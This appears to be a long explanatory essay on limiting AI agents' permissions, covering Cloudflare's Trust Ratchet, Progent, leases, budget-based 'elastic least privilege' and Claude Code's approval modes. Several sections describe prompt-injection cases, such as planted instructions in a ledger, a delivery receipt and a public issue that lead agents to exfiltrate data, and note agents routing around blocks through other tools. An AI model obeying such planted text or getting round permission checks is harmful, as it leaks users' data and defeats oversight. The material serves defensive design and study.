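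Administrators can also check an exception before they make it. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, built a tool that runs a trimmed copy of a web application under the old and new settings and lists the requests whose outcome changes. They tried it on 193 published configurations and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. One configuration blocked public access to database files ending in ".sql" but not to a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz". A check like this would show an administrator that a fix meant for Alice would also let in every student.

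The reply is therefore right that an organisation can often deal with workarounds without loosening its general rules. But granting an exception faster still adds a permission, if only temporarily. The reply supports a tighten-only audit as long as people have another quick way to get access, but it gives little support to a rule that blocks every way of getting it.

### What may not apply to software

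The compliance budget describes people who get tired and weigh their own convenience against a rule. There is little reason to expect an agent to accept several refusals and then lose patience, and agents don't lend out their logins as a "professional courtesy", as some clinicians do. Agents do sometimes look for another route after a refusal, but research on staff morale is a poor guide to when they will.

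People who run agents have limited patience, and some switch off an agent's permission prompts. People also repair agents' access, so the findings on administrators carry over more directly. Shen and colleagues point out that the account a database refuses often belongs to an application, not to the person who complained. Diagnosis may be even harder with an agent, because the administrator may have to work out whether the system refused the user, the agent or one of the agent's tools. An agent that repaired access itself could make the same mistakes as administrators if it relied on the same vague logs and forum advice.

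Shared credentials make permissions harder to audit and tighten, whatever the reason for sharing them. If five agents use one token, the log may record all their work under a single account. An auditor would struggle to tell which agent needs which permission, and could not remove a permission from one agent without removing it from all five.

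## Cloudflare's design: permissions that only shrink during a task

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model gives every task its own short-lived credential, so an auditor can tell which task each recorded action belongs to. Silverlock, who published the design in August 2026, also wanted an agent's permissions to depend on what it has already done. Reading a company's accounts and messaging a supplier may each be safe alone, but an agent that has read the accounts can leak them in a message to the supplier.

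### How a task gets its permissions

Someone first writes a task template, which lists the operations that one type of task may involve. A template might let the agent read three named database tables and post to one channel. Every run of the task uses the same template, so a company needs only one policy for each type of task.

When a task starts, a component called the Access Engine keeps only the permissions that appear in the template and that both the agent's service and whoever started the task already hold. It then applies any restrictions the data owner has set. The remaining permissions form the capability ceiling, the most the agent can do in that task. A carelessly broad template therefore can't give a junior employee's agent an administrator's access.

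The agent's credential expires by the end of the task. It works only with a cryptographic key held by the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. The model never receives the key, so an attacker who stole the credential alone could not use it elsewhere.

The harness checks each tool call and refuses anything the task's policy does not name. It freezes the whole request, including details such as the recipient, before the check and then executes that same request, so nothing can change in between. The network separately limits which destinations the agent can reach, even through other programs the agent starts. If a bug in the harness let a forbidden request through, the network might still stop it. Neither check relies on instructions in the agent's prompt, because text planted in a document could lead the model to ignore them.

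### The Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet removes permissions when a particular event occurs, such as the agent reading protected data. The operator declares in advance which events count and what each one removes. If *C*₀ is the capability ceiling and *R*(*e*ₖ) is the set of permissions that the *k*th event removes, then

*C*ₖ = *C*ₖ₋₁ \ *R*(*e*ₖ)

where \ means "without". Since nothing in this rule adds a permission, the same events leave the agent with the same permissions whatever order they happen in. But the order can decide whether the agent finishes its work, because it may need a permission before an event removes it.

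The restrictions apply to the whole task, including work the agent runs in parallel. Suppose one part of the agent requests the company's accounts while another has an open connection to a supplier. If the harness released the accounts a second before the network closed the connection, the agent could send them out in that second.

The harness therefore withholds the data until every enforcement point confirms that it has switched to the tighter rules and cleared its stored decisions. The harness also cancels or finishes older work, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. If any confirmation doesn't arrive, the agent doesn't get the data. When a response can be classified as sensitive or not only from its contents, the system holds the whole response until it has classified it.

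This protects the data but makes the system less reliable, because one unresponsive component can stop a legitimate task. It also delays every protected read that triggers a change.

Nobody can restore a removed permission during the task, even if they think the restriction is a mistake. Human approvers can release a high-risk action that the current rules allow for, but they can't widen the rules. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more flexible monitor, which revokes a fixed set of tools after an agent reads untrusted content but can grant tools in response to trusted input. This would be more convenient if the user realised halfway through that the agent needed another tool. However, the user may be relying on the agent's explanation of why it needs the tool, which the untrusted content could have influenced.

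### The nightly finance task

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's payments every night. It fetches a settlement report from the company's payment processor, reads two internal ledgers to compare them with the report, and posts a short summary for the finance team. Its capability ceiling lasts ten minutes and covers these actions, plus contacting vendor support about certain exceptions.

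The agent fetches the report first. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness withholds it while the Trust Ratchet closes the connections to the processor and to vendor support. The two ledgers and the finance channel stay open. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the agent receives the report and then reads the ledgers.

One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. If the model tries to follow it, the harness blocks the attempt, and the network would also block a direct connection to the same destination. The task's original permissions allowed the support operation, so a policy that stayed fixed during the task would have let the agent send the data.

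The agent can still post to the finance channel, but only results that a trusted program has accepted. The program accepts only a status and numerical totals, with a size limit and no free text. It stores the result and returns an identifier. The posting tool takes only that identifier, so the agent can't paste the account history into its summary.

The example also shows how the rule can block legitimate work. The agent loses access to vendor support before it can compare the report with the ledgers, so it can't contact support about any discrepancy it finds. If the report were incomplete, the agent couldn't fetch it again. And if the policy protected the ledgers in the same way, an agent that read a ledger first could never fetch the report. Someone can plan the right order of steps for a job that runs every night, but this is much harder for an agent whose user may ask for anything.

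A new task could restore access to vendor support, but any protected data passed to it keeps its classification, and the new task starts under the corresponding restrictions. Otherwise an agent could get around the Trust Ratchet by passing protected data to a new task. An authorised process can lower the classification, for instance after removing the sensitive parts. The new task could then send vendor support a description of the discrepancy without the account history.

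Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker controlled an approved destination or if the permitted output were too broad. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, it can't prevent leaks through an output that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. The finance agent's fixed message format helps because it limits both content and quantity.

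### How the Grant Review Loop changes later tasks

A review called the Grant Review Loop compares each template with records of what happened when agents used it, and can propose narrower or wider permissions. The person responsible for the policy decides whether to accept each proposal, and accepted changes apply only to future tasks.

The loop proposes removing a permission that has gone unused across many successful runs. It proposes adding one only if refusals recur and coincide with failed work, and the task's definition and the resource's owner both support the change.

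Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. In the finance example, someone could plant the same instruction in the ledger every night. An auditor who counted only refusals might decide that the agent needed access to vendor support and grant it, as the attacker intended. Checking whether the work failed would help, because the agent could still have posted its summary each night, which would suggest that it didn't need the access. But a planted instruction could also tell the agent to abandon the job when support is unavailable, so somebody still has to judge whether the request makes sense.

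Reviewing only successful runs also makes it easier to remove a permission kept for rare recoveries, because an agent tends to need it on nights when something goes wrong. For example, the finance agent might never contact vendor support until the processor fails to provide a report.

Silverlock also expects a broad ratchet policy to block harmless work, particularly while the classifications are coarse. If a company marked everything in its finance folder as protected, an agent that opened a list of public holidays could lose the ability to email a customer. The operator can use such refusals to refine the next template. A tighten-only rule would forbid loosening it, giving template writers a reason to make templates permissive from the start.

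The records come from the harness, the network and the other controls rather than from the model's account of what it did. This matters because a planted instruction that changes an agent's behaviour can also change its explanation. The records distinguish reading data from changing or deleting it, and link each action to the person or system that started the task. They can still have gaps, for example where network records show an encrypted connection but not its contents.

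### Missing measurements

The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, which describes the parts a system needs and what each must guarantee. Silverlock recommends starting with one limited agent but doesn't report how many attacks the design stops in use, how many legitimate tasks it blocks or how long agents wait for protected data. Silverlock also gives no figures for how often the Grant Review Loop proposes adding a permission or how often those proposals are right.

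A company could get much of this evidence by running the same tasks with the Trust Ratchet on and off, with and without planted instructions. It would need to count completed tasks as well as leaks, since an agent that receives no data can't leak any. How much the ratchet hinders the agent would probably vary a good deal between a nightly reconciliation and an open-ended research task.

The design also assumes that each task runs under a single authority, fixed before the task starts. If a team shares an agent and only some members may see revenue figures, the agent can leak those figures in its answers to the others. Limiting the agent to data everyone may see would prevent this but make it less useful. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet solve this problem completely.

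### High-water marks and over-classification

The idea of restricting what happens after someone reads sensitive data is much older than AI agents. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon did classified work on ADEPT-50, a system that let several people share an IBM mainframe. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes how it classified new files automatically.

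For each session, the system recorded the highest classification of any file the user had opened and all the special categories those files belonged to. If *A*ₖ is the recorded classification after *k* files and *S*ₖ is the recorded set of categories, then

*A*ₖ = max(*A*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) and *S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *s*ₖ

where *a*ₖ and *s*ₖ are the classification and categories of the *k*th file, and ∪ combines two sets. Weissman called this record a high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves around a bathtub. It could rise during a session but never fall. If an officer opened a secret report and then wrote an unrelated supply list, the system classified the list as secret.

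Weissman acknowledged that the scheme "tends to overclassify" files created late in a session. In the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, the mathematician who prepared the formal version of the model, described a worse problem for users. Schaefer travelled to the Pentagon almost every week to help convert databases, and recalled that the marks confused and frustrated users there. Someone could create or edit a file, close it and then be unable to open it again. The system also restricted a new file to people who had access to every file used in the session, which soon left only one person with access.

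In *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) described the interface more favorably, as acceptable to its users. Landwehr based this partly on conversations with Schaefer and Weissman, so the difference may come from hindsight. Neither account gives the number of overclassified files or the time people lost.

High-water marks also protected less than the Trust Ratchet is meant to. They set the classification of new files but did not close existing outputs, so a malicious program could copy secret data into an existing unclassified file. Landwehr also warned that routine over-classification would lead to routine downgrading, which would make mistakes and deliberate violations harder to notice. If the Agent Access Model often restricts harmless tasks, staff may likewise have to lower the classification of harmless data many times a day and could easily miss a dangerous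 request.

A possible remedy is to track the sensitivity of each piece of data rather than of a whole session. Costa, Köpf and colleagues apply this approach to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Somebody has to label the data sources first, as Shi and colleagues note. Tracking also becomes difficult once a model has combined several sources in an answer, because the system can't rely on the model to identify which sentence came from which source.

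### One-way rules in operating systems

Newer operating systems have one-way rules for ordinary programs. According to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the manual page for the pledge function, a program can declare which of about three dozen groups of operations it will need. It loses access to the rest, and later declarations can only shorten the list. For example, a program could read its settings and then give up the ability to open files before it handles data from the internet. If the program attempts an operation it has given up, in most cases the operating system terminates the program by default.

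Permissions that only shrink during a task suit ordinary programs better than agents, because a program's code shows what it will still need. An agent may give up a permission that it turns out to need two steps later.

Pledge also allows a kind of fresh start. When one program launches another, the new program begins without these restrictions unless the first has set limits for it. The Agent Access Model is stricter because a new task needs fresh authorisation and protected data keeps its restrictions.

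Linux has a narrower rule, set by a flag called no_new_privs. Some programs gain extra privileges when another program launches them. A program can prevent this by setting the flag, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*. Any programs it launches inherit the flag, and none of them can remove it. The flag leaves existing privileges in place, and a program that already has enough of them can still change its own access in other ways.

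Setting the flag to make a system safer can also leave a program with more access than the administrator intended. Linux security software sometimes applies tighter restrictions when a new program starts, and the flag may prevent this too.

### Progent's measured results

Shi and colleagues' Progent narrows an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. Unlike Cloudflare's design, it has been tested against simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent noticeably worse at its tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

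In these main tests, the researchers had the approver accept every request to widen the permissions, to simulate a careless user, so refusals did not contribute to the results. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which a language model wrote from the user's request before seeing any untrusted data. When the researchers kept that policy fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

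They also tested a version that refused every request to widen permissions. It let the fewest attacks succeed of the fully automatic versions. Accepting every request let slightly more attacks succeed, but the agent completed more of its tasks than it did with a fixed policy. If every request is refused, the agent still can't complete the tasks that a fixed policy prevents, because it never gets a permission that the first policy left out.

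If permissions can only be removed during a task, the agent has to start with every permission the task might need. With the emailed to-do list, Progent can request Slack access after the agent reads the email. Under Cloudflare's design, the template would have to include Slack from the beginning, or the agent would need a new task. This design keeps an untrusted email from influencing what the agent is allowed to do next, but the agent starts with more permissions.

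When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attacks succeeded. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject a malicious address. Someone who has already approved 30 harmless requests that day may be less careful.

Progent's reviewers might not get many requests, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. But one task can involve several updates. If each had an independent 6% chance of needing approval, the user would be interrupted at least once in about 27% of tasks with five updates and about 71% of tasks with 20. The burden would be modest for short tasks but could become considerable for an agent that works all day.

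When Progent blocks an action, its default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments and carry on. This is less risky if Progent checks every alternative. But when Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its external tools, it can't check the agent's built-in tools, so the agent might use one of those to get around the block.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to planted instructions and to refusals. Two newer models in the study resisted most attacks even without Progent. For one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%. Attacks designed to manipulate Progent's policy updates raised the success rate only slightly.

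*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the user's authority sets a fixed upper limit and the agent receives narrower leases within it. A separate program, not the model, decides whether to grant each lease. The agent uses up a lease when it acts, so it doesn't have to hold every permission from the start of the task.

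## Permissions that expire on their own

A lease removes a permission without anyone having to notice that the agent has finished with it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, set out to measure how much unnecessary access this can avoid within a single task. At each step they count the permissions that the agent could use but that the step doesn't require, and then they add up the counts:

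total excess = |*A*₁ \ *P*₁| + |*A*₂ \ *P*₂| + … + |*A*ₙ \ *P*ₙ|

where *A*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent could use at step *t*, *P*ₜ is the set that the step requires, and the vertical bars mean the number of permissions in a set.

Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step requires its own permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of 6. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, it has 0, 1 and then 2 unnecessary permissions, for a total of 3. If each permission lasts only for its own step, the total is 0. The agent can do the same work in all three cases.

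### A replay of 12 tasks

Yu and colleagues applied the measure to 12 short tasks they had written, four each for storage, communication and cloud services. They replayed the same actions under four regimes. Under full access, the agent could use every permission in the relevant field, including many that its task did not need. The other three regimes were those in the example above. The table gives the average excess for each regime and breaks it down by cause.

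| Regime | Held before first use | Held after last use | Never needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| All of the task's permissions throughout | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Each permission from first use onwards | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit of usage records could remove the permissions that the agent never needed, which account for most of the excess under full access. It would leave the other 26, because the agent uses those permissions at some point in the task. Leases can reduce this part of the excess because they limit both which permissions the agent holds and when it holds them.

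The averages of 26 and 13 follow from the lengths of the tasks, which ranged from four to seven steps. Every step required exactly one permission, and no task required the same one twice, so a task with *n* steps scores *n*(*n* − 1) if the agent holds every permission throughout, and half that if it collects permissions as it goes. The replay confirms that the measure works as intended, but it isn't evidence of how agents behave. On the same assumptions, a 50-step task would score 2,450 or 1,225, which suggests that excess access grows quickly in long tasks. Real agents often use the same few permissions repeatedly, which would lower these figures.

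The score of zero for leases needs even more caution, because Yu and colleagues gave the lease policy each step's exact requirements in advance. They describe the result as an upper bound on what leases could achieve. A real system would have to work out what the agent needs and could get this wrong. The tasks also contained no alternative routes or repeated permissions, so they didn't test how the policy handles an agent that goes back to check a file it has already read.

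### One planted instruction

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues let a small language model, Qwen2 7B, choose its own actions in a simulated mailbox. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, after sending the reply, the model received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outsider.

The model tried to obey in all 12 runs. In the nine runs under the regimes with lasting permissions, it still had permission to send the message and did so each time. In the three runs with leases, the permission had expired, so the system refused and the model then archived the original message. The model completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

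The three runs under each regime went the same way, so they amount to one example per regime. Qwen2 7B dates from 2024, and a newer model might have ignored the receipt. The timing also favored leases, because the planted instruction arrived just after the agent had finished using the permission the attacker wanted. An instruction hidden in the original message might have influenced the reply, which the agent still had permission to send.

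### Deciding what the next step needs

Outside an experiment, nobody can tell the system exactly what each step will require. Surapani and colleagues describe just-in-time provisioning, in which the system waits until the agent proposes an action, then issues a permission only if the action fits the agent's assignment and the circumstances.

The agent needs a credential before it can ask for one, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. Their solution is to give the agent an initial credential that proves its identity but doesn't authorise any action. A thief who copied that credential could not automatically open the agent's files.

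It is harder to describe the assignment in a form that other systems can check. A user may have approved "prepare the quarterly accounts", but the database that receives a request has no standard way to represent that purpose or to test whether reading a given table serves it. Surapani and colleagues note that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for describing such purposes.

A lease also has to end everywhere at once. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. They surveyed 435 works related to agents that retain information between tasks and found that researchers had paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve this information than to how they give it up.

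### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which the agent requests the permissions it needs and pays more for more powerful ones.

The agent's owner sets a baseline of permissions, which the agent holds at no cost, and a wider envelope of permissions it may lease. The agent can't get anything outside the envelope unless the owner changes the policy. The organisation's security team also sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations of permissions no matter how much the agent could pay.

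One of the ceiling's rules comes from Meta's published guidance for AI agents. In one session, an agent may combine any two of the following, but not all three: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate with the outside. For example, if the coding assistant reads public issues and private code, it may not write to a public repository in the same session.

This restriction remains after a lease ends, because the agent may still have the private code in its working memory. A session ends only when the system discards everything the agent has read, and the agent can't start a new one by itself. Any helper agents it creates inherit the restriction. The record of what the agent has accessed can therefore only grow during a session, much as in Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet, even though its permissions can grow and shrink.

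### What a lease costs

Parkinson and colleagues give each permission a weight, *w*, according to what the agent could do with it. They suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which includes changing who has access. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases:

longest lease = *L* ÷ *w*

If *L* is 60 minutes, the agent can hold a read permission for an hour, a write permission for 20 minutes and an administrative permission for just under seven minutes.

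The agent pays for every minute that it holds a lease. If it holds several, the total cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If *φ* is the fraction of the combination already present, then

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*)

The value of *s* is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The formula would give an infinite price for the third, but the system refuses the request instead. Since *s* applies to every lease, opening private code also raises the price of the permissions an agent has already leased.

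The other multiplier, *h*, makes repeated requests more expensive:

*h* = 1 + *λ* × (2^(−*a*₁/*T*) + 2^(−*a*₂/*T*) + …)

where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the ages of the agent's earlier requests, including those the system refused. The operator chooses *λ*, which sets how much each request counts, and *T*, the time it takes for its effect to halve. In the examples from Parkinson and colleagues, a request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to *h*, and one made half an hour ago adds 0.125.

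The agent's leases draw on a budget that refills continuously up to a limit. In the examples, the limit is 600 units and the budget refills at 5 units a minute. The system grants a new lease only if the budget could sustain it and the existing leases for ten minutes. Otherwise, it refers the request to the owner. If the budget reaches zero, all the leases end immediately.

This limits how much extra access the agent can hold, whatever instructions it has received. Over any period, multiply each lease's weight by the minutes the agent holds it, and the total can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra credit from the owner. For one hour, the limit is 600 + 300 = 900. That is enough to keep 15 repositories readable for the whole hour at the lowest rate, or five at the triple rate for a session with two elements of the forbidden combination.

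Limiting how long an agent has access only partly limits the harm it can do, since it can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore say that an operation should either require approval each time or fall under the ceiling if its misuse couldn't be undone.

While it plans, the agent can see how much the permission for each tool would add to its costs and how much its unused leases are costing. It can end a lease early to save money. When the system refuses a request, it gives the reason and suggests a cheaper alternative if there is one.

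### A build fix and a planted instruction

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this by returning to their coding assistant example. The assistant's user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. Its baseline covers only the issues in the two public repositories, but it can lease access to the code in all 50. The figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, so they show how the rules work but aren't evidence about real agents.

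At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in the public repository the user maintains. Public issues count as untrusted input, so one element of the forbidden combination is already present. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Also writing to a public repository would add a second element and raise the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

The assistant spends six minutes and 9 units reading the code to find the fault. It then leases write access. Its earlier request has raised the price slightly, to about 14 units a minute, so the next six minutes cost 84 units. It ends both leases, having spent 93 units in total.

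An assistant that had leased both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units. Ending both leases after 12 minutes would have reduced that to 144, so most of the saving comes from giving the permissions up promptly. Waiting to request write access saves only the remaining 51 units.

At minute 90, in a new session, the assistant summarises the issues in the other public repository. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant follows the instruction and, from minute 92, requests access to one private repository every minute. The session now includes untrusted input and sensitive data, which triples the basic price, and the repeated requests raise it further. By the eighth repository, the assistant is spending 49.3 units a minute.

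The budget doesn't cover the ninth request, so the system refers it to the owner and adds the next 21 requests to it. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that should only involve summarising issues. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and all eight leases end more than 40 minutes early.

The assistant also tries to publish the code at minutes 96 and 125. The ceiling blocks both attempts, even though the assistant no longer has access to any private repository by the second. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling, rather than the budget, prevents the leak. The budget still lets the assistant read each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, which would be plenty of time to copy their contents.

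### Budgets for people

The idea of an access budget is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised how the military classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON PANEL CALLS FOR "RADICAL CHANGE" OF CLASSIFICATION SYSTEM* (2004), the group wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and then to share information until the risk reached "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". A system that accepted no risk would halt operations.

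JASON had seen people work around the existing rules. Some gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings. The Washington Times (2004) reported that frustrated military personnel often bypassed the system altogether.

The group proposed requiring risk tokens for access. Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. Riskier forms of access, such as a paper copy, would require more tokens. The organisation could limit its total risk by limiting the number of tokens it issued.

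Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, suggested letting employees buy and sell these tokens, so that access would go to the people who valued it most. In their simulations, a market achieved a better balance of risk and benefit than central allocation. But they assumed that employees behave rationally and that people can estimate risks and benefits reasonably well. They also recognised that someone without enough tokens might be unable to work, and that others might hoard theirs.

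*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for workplaces such as hospitals, where an administrator can't predict everything staff will need. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff used an override for 17% of the records they opened. In one month, staff opened 54% of active records this way at least once. There were so many overrides that checking them for misuse had become impractical.

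Salim and colleagues propose a system in which each staff member has a limited budget for all their access, and access outside their usual role uses more of it. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week. Opening a certain kind of record uses 7 units for someone whose role includes it, but 35 for the intern. The intern can open one in an emergency, but can't browse hundreds. An administrator can concentrate on the exceptions that use the most units and on people who run out of budget early.

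Salim and colleagues had not tested this with staff. They worried that some people would avoid access they needed in order to save their budget, while others would rush to spend what remained before it expired. It was also unclear how large each person's budget should be. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* observed that earlier research had focused more on how to introduce budgets than on their size.

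Some of these problems may be smaller for agents. A person would soon tire of comparing prices before opening every file, but an agent can do so at every step. Its budget can also refill every minute, so there is no deadline to spend it by. But Salim and colleagues expected people to spend carefully partly because running out would attract an audit. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so Parkinson and colleagues rely on the system to enforce the limit.

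### Weak points in elastic least privilege

The unit values are arbitrary, as Parkinson and colleagues accept. They argue that the order matters more than the exact numbers and that the limits on access hold whatever weights the operator chooses. Molloy and colleagues had defended risk tokens similarly, noting that every access control system depends on guesses about risk. But a limit of 600 units may mean little if the weights ignore important differences. For example, reading a private repository of old test data would use as many units as reading one that contains customers' passwords, because both involve a read permission and sensitive data.

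An attacker could also use up the budget to stop legitimate work. Suppose the planted instruction in the example kept the assistant requesting one repository a minute until minute 121, and the user asked for another build fix at minute 140. The budget would have recovered to about 150 units, but because of the earlier requests, new leases would take almost five times as many units as usual. The assistant would have enough units to read the public code but not to get write access, so it would have to wait for the owner. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as an acceptable failure, since it causes delay without exposing data and gives auditors a reason to investigate.

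The size of the budget is similarly hard to set. If it is too small, the agent keeps running out during ordinary work, and if it is too large, the prices have little effect. Parkinson and colleagues propose sending requests that exceed the budget to the owner instead of refusing them, but this could cause approval fatigue. They suggest testing whether owners make better decisions when the system combines related requests and explains them using its own records instead of the agent's account.

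The ceiling can also block work that the owner wants done. If a company decides to release some of its private code, an agent that has read both the code and public comments on it can't publish the result. As with the Trust Ratchet, a fresh start doesn't help if the agent needs the same material again. The owner would have to approve an exception or have a trusted process remove anything sensitive first.

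Visible prices may also reveal where sensitive data is kept. If one repository costs more to read than another, an agent under an attacker's influence can infer that it contains something sensitive. Salim and colleagues earlier raised a similar concern about hospitals, where an unusually expensive record might belong to a famous patient and attract curious staff. Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing only broad price bands, although this would make it harder for an agent to compare its options.

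The hardest requirement to meet is that the system must track every permission the agent can use. If a tool still holds the user's old GitHub token with access to every repository, the agent may be able to act through that tool without drawing on its budget. The budget would then show modest use while the agent's real access remained almost unlimited. Short leases are also harder to enforce with existing technology. GitHub can already issue tokens for named repositories that expire after an hour, but a 20-minute lease would need a way to cancel the token early or an intermediary that stopped forwarding the agent's requests.

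Nobody yet knows whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. An agent might ignore them, or save so much of its budget that it leaves the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment that would compare agents with no price information, agents told to use the least access they need, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have a budget. If seeing prices were enough to change agents' choices, a company could add prices to its existing tools fairly cheaply. If only the enforced budget made a difference, the company would have to build the whole system.

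### When to change the baseline

Leases don't work well for permissions that an agent uses constantly. In the build-fix example, holding read and write access uses at least 12 units a minute, while the budget refills at 5 a minute. An assistant that edited code all day would exhaust a full budget in under 90 minutes, and sooner once its renewals started using more units.

The audit of leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose is meant to catch such cases. If the threshold were leasing a permission in eight of the last ten tasks, the audit would soon propose adding write access to the assistant's baseline, so the assistant would no longer need to lease it. The proposed baseline has to comply with the ceiling and with a separate policy on standing permissions, which may forbid an agent to hold permanently a permission that it may lease for 20 minutes. The owner then decides whether to accept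 the proposal, as with proposals to remove unused permissions.

Adding a permission can have side effects that don't show up in a count of leases. If write access to a public repository joined the assistant's baseline, every session would begin with two elements of the forbidden combination. The assistant could no longer read private code, and other permissions would be harder to lease. An owner who works with both public and private code might do better to leave the baseline alone or to run two assistants with different permissions.

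Parkinson and colleagues also accept that a series of reasonable additions can leave an agent with too much access. An owner might approve one permission a month, each with good evidence of regular use, and end the year with 12 more standing permissions. The proposals to remove permissions may not correct this. Once an agent has a standing permission, it has less reason to look for a safer alternative, so it may keep using the permission and never trigger its removal. The owner could review the whole baseline each time the audit proposes an addition. A higher threshold for additions would also slow the growth, but it would mean more leases and more requests to the owner. Parkinson and colleagues suggest replaying past records to find a suitable balance.

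A tighten-only rule would allow the proposals to remove permissions but not the proposals to add them. Leases would make this much less disruptive than it would have been at Netflix, because an agent could still lease a permission that an audit had removed from the baseline by mistake, without anyone reversing the audit. But a permission needed every day would keep using up the budget and generating requests to the owner. And if the rule also let audits shrink the envelope, the agent could not lease back a permission removed from it.

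## Coding agents: how users move from approving each action to standing permission

Parkinson and colleagues want an agent to bother its owner only when its budget runs short. Coding agents mostly started instead by asking the user before almost every action that could change something. The best-documented case is Claude Code, whose developer, Anthropic, has published figures on how users answer these requests and how many users switch them off.

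### Prompts, rules and modes

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). Anthropic described these defaults as "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The user could approve an action once, approve it and choose "don't ask again", or refuse it.

A single approval covers one action. Choosing "don't ask again" creates a standing permission, as does writing an allow rule, a line in a settings file naming commands the agent may run without asking. Bypass mode, turned on with an option Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions", switches off the prompts altogether. The agent can then do almost anything its user could do on the same computer.

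Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" choices silently widen an agent's access. This is privilege creep on a small scale, since a rule a tired developer adds for one command may still be there a year after the project ends.

Claude Code limits who can widen its permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings files cannot switch a user into bypass mode, or into auto mode, in which an AI model answers the permission prompts. Otherwise, a stranger could publish a project that removed the prompts for anyone who opened it.

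### Trust, habit or selection

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, which summarizes the same study, gives a figure of over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

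Growing trust probably explains part of the change. But Anthropic noted that Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so some may simply have been adjusting that setting to suit their preferences (reproduced in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Beginners may not know that the setting exists.

The figures also compare different groups of people, because many new users never reach 750 sessions. Suppose 20% of users always auto-approve everything and the rest never do. The share among experienced users would still reach 40% if the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to keep using the product. That is a large difference, but people who dislike constant prompts and don't turn them off have an obvious reason to leave.

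Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. This makes it more plausible that some developers were inclined to give agents more autonomy from the start, although a single survey can't rule out that they acquired this preference later.

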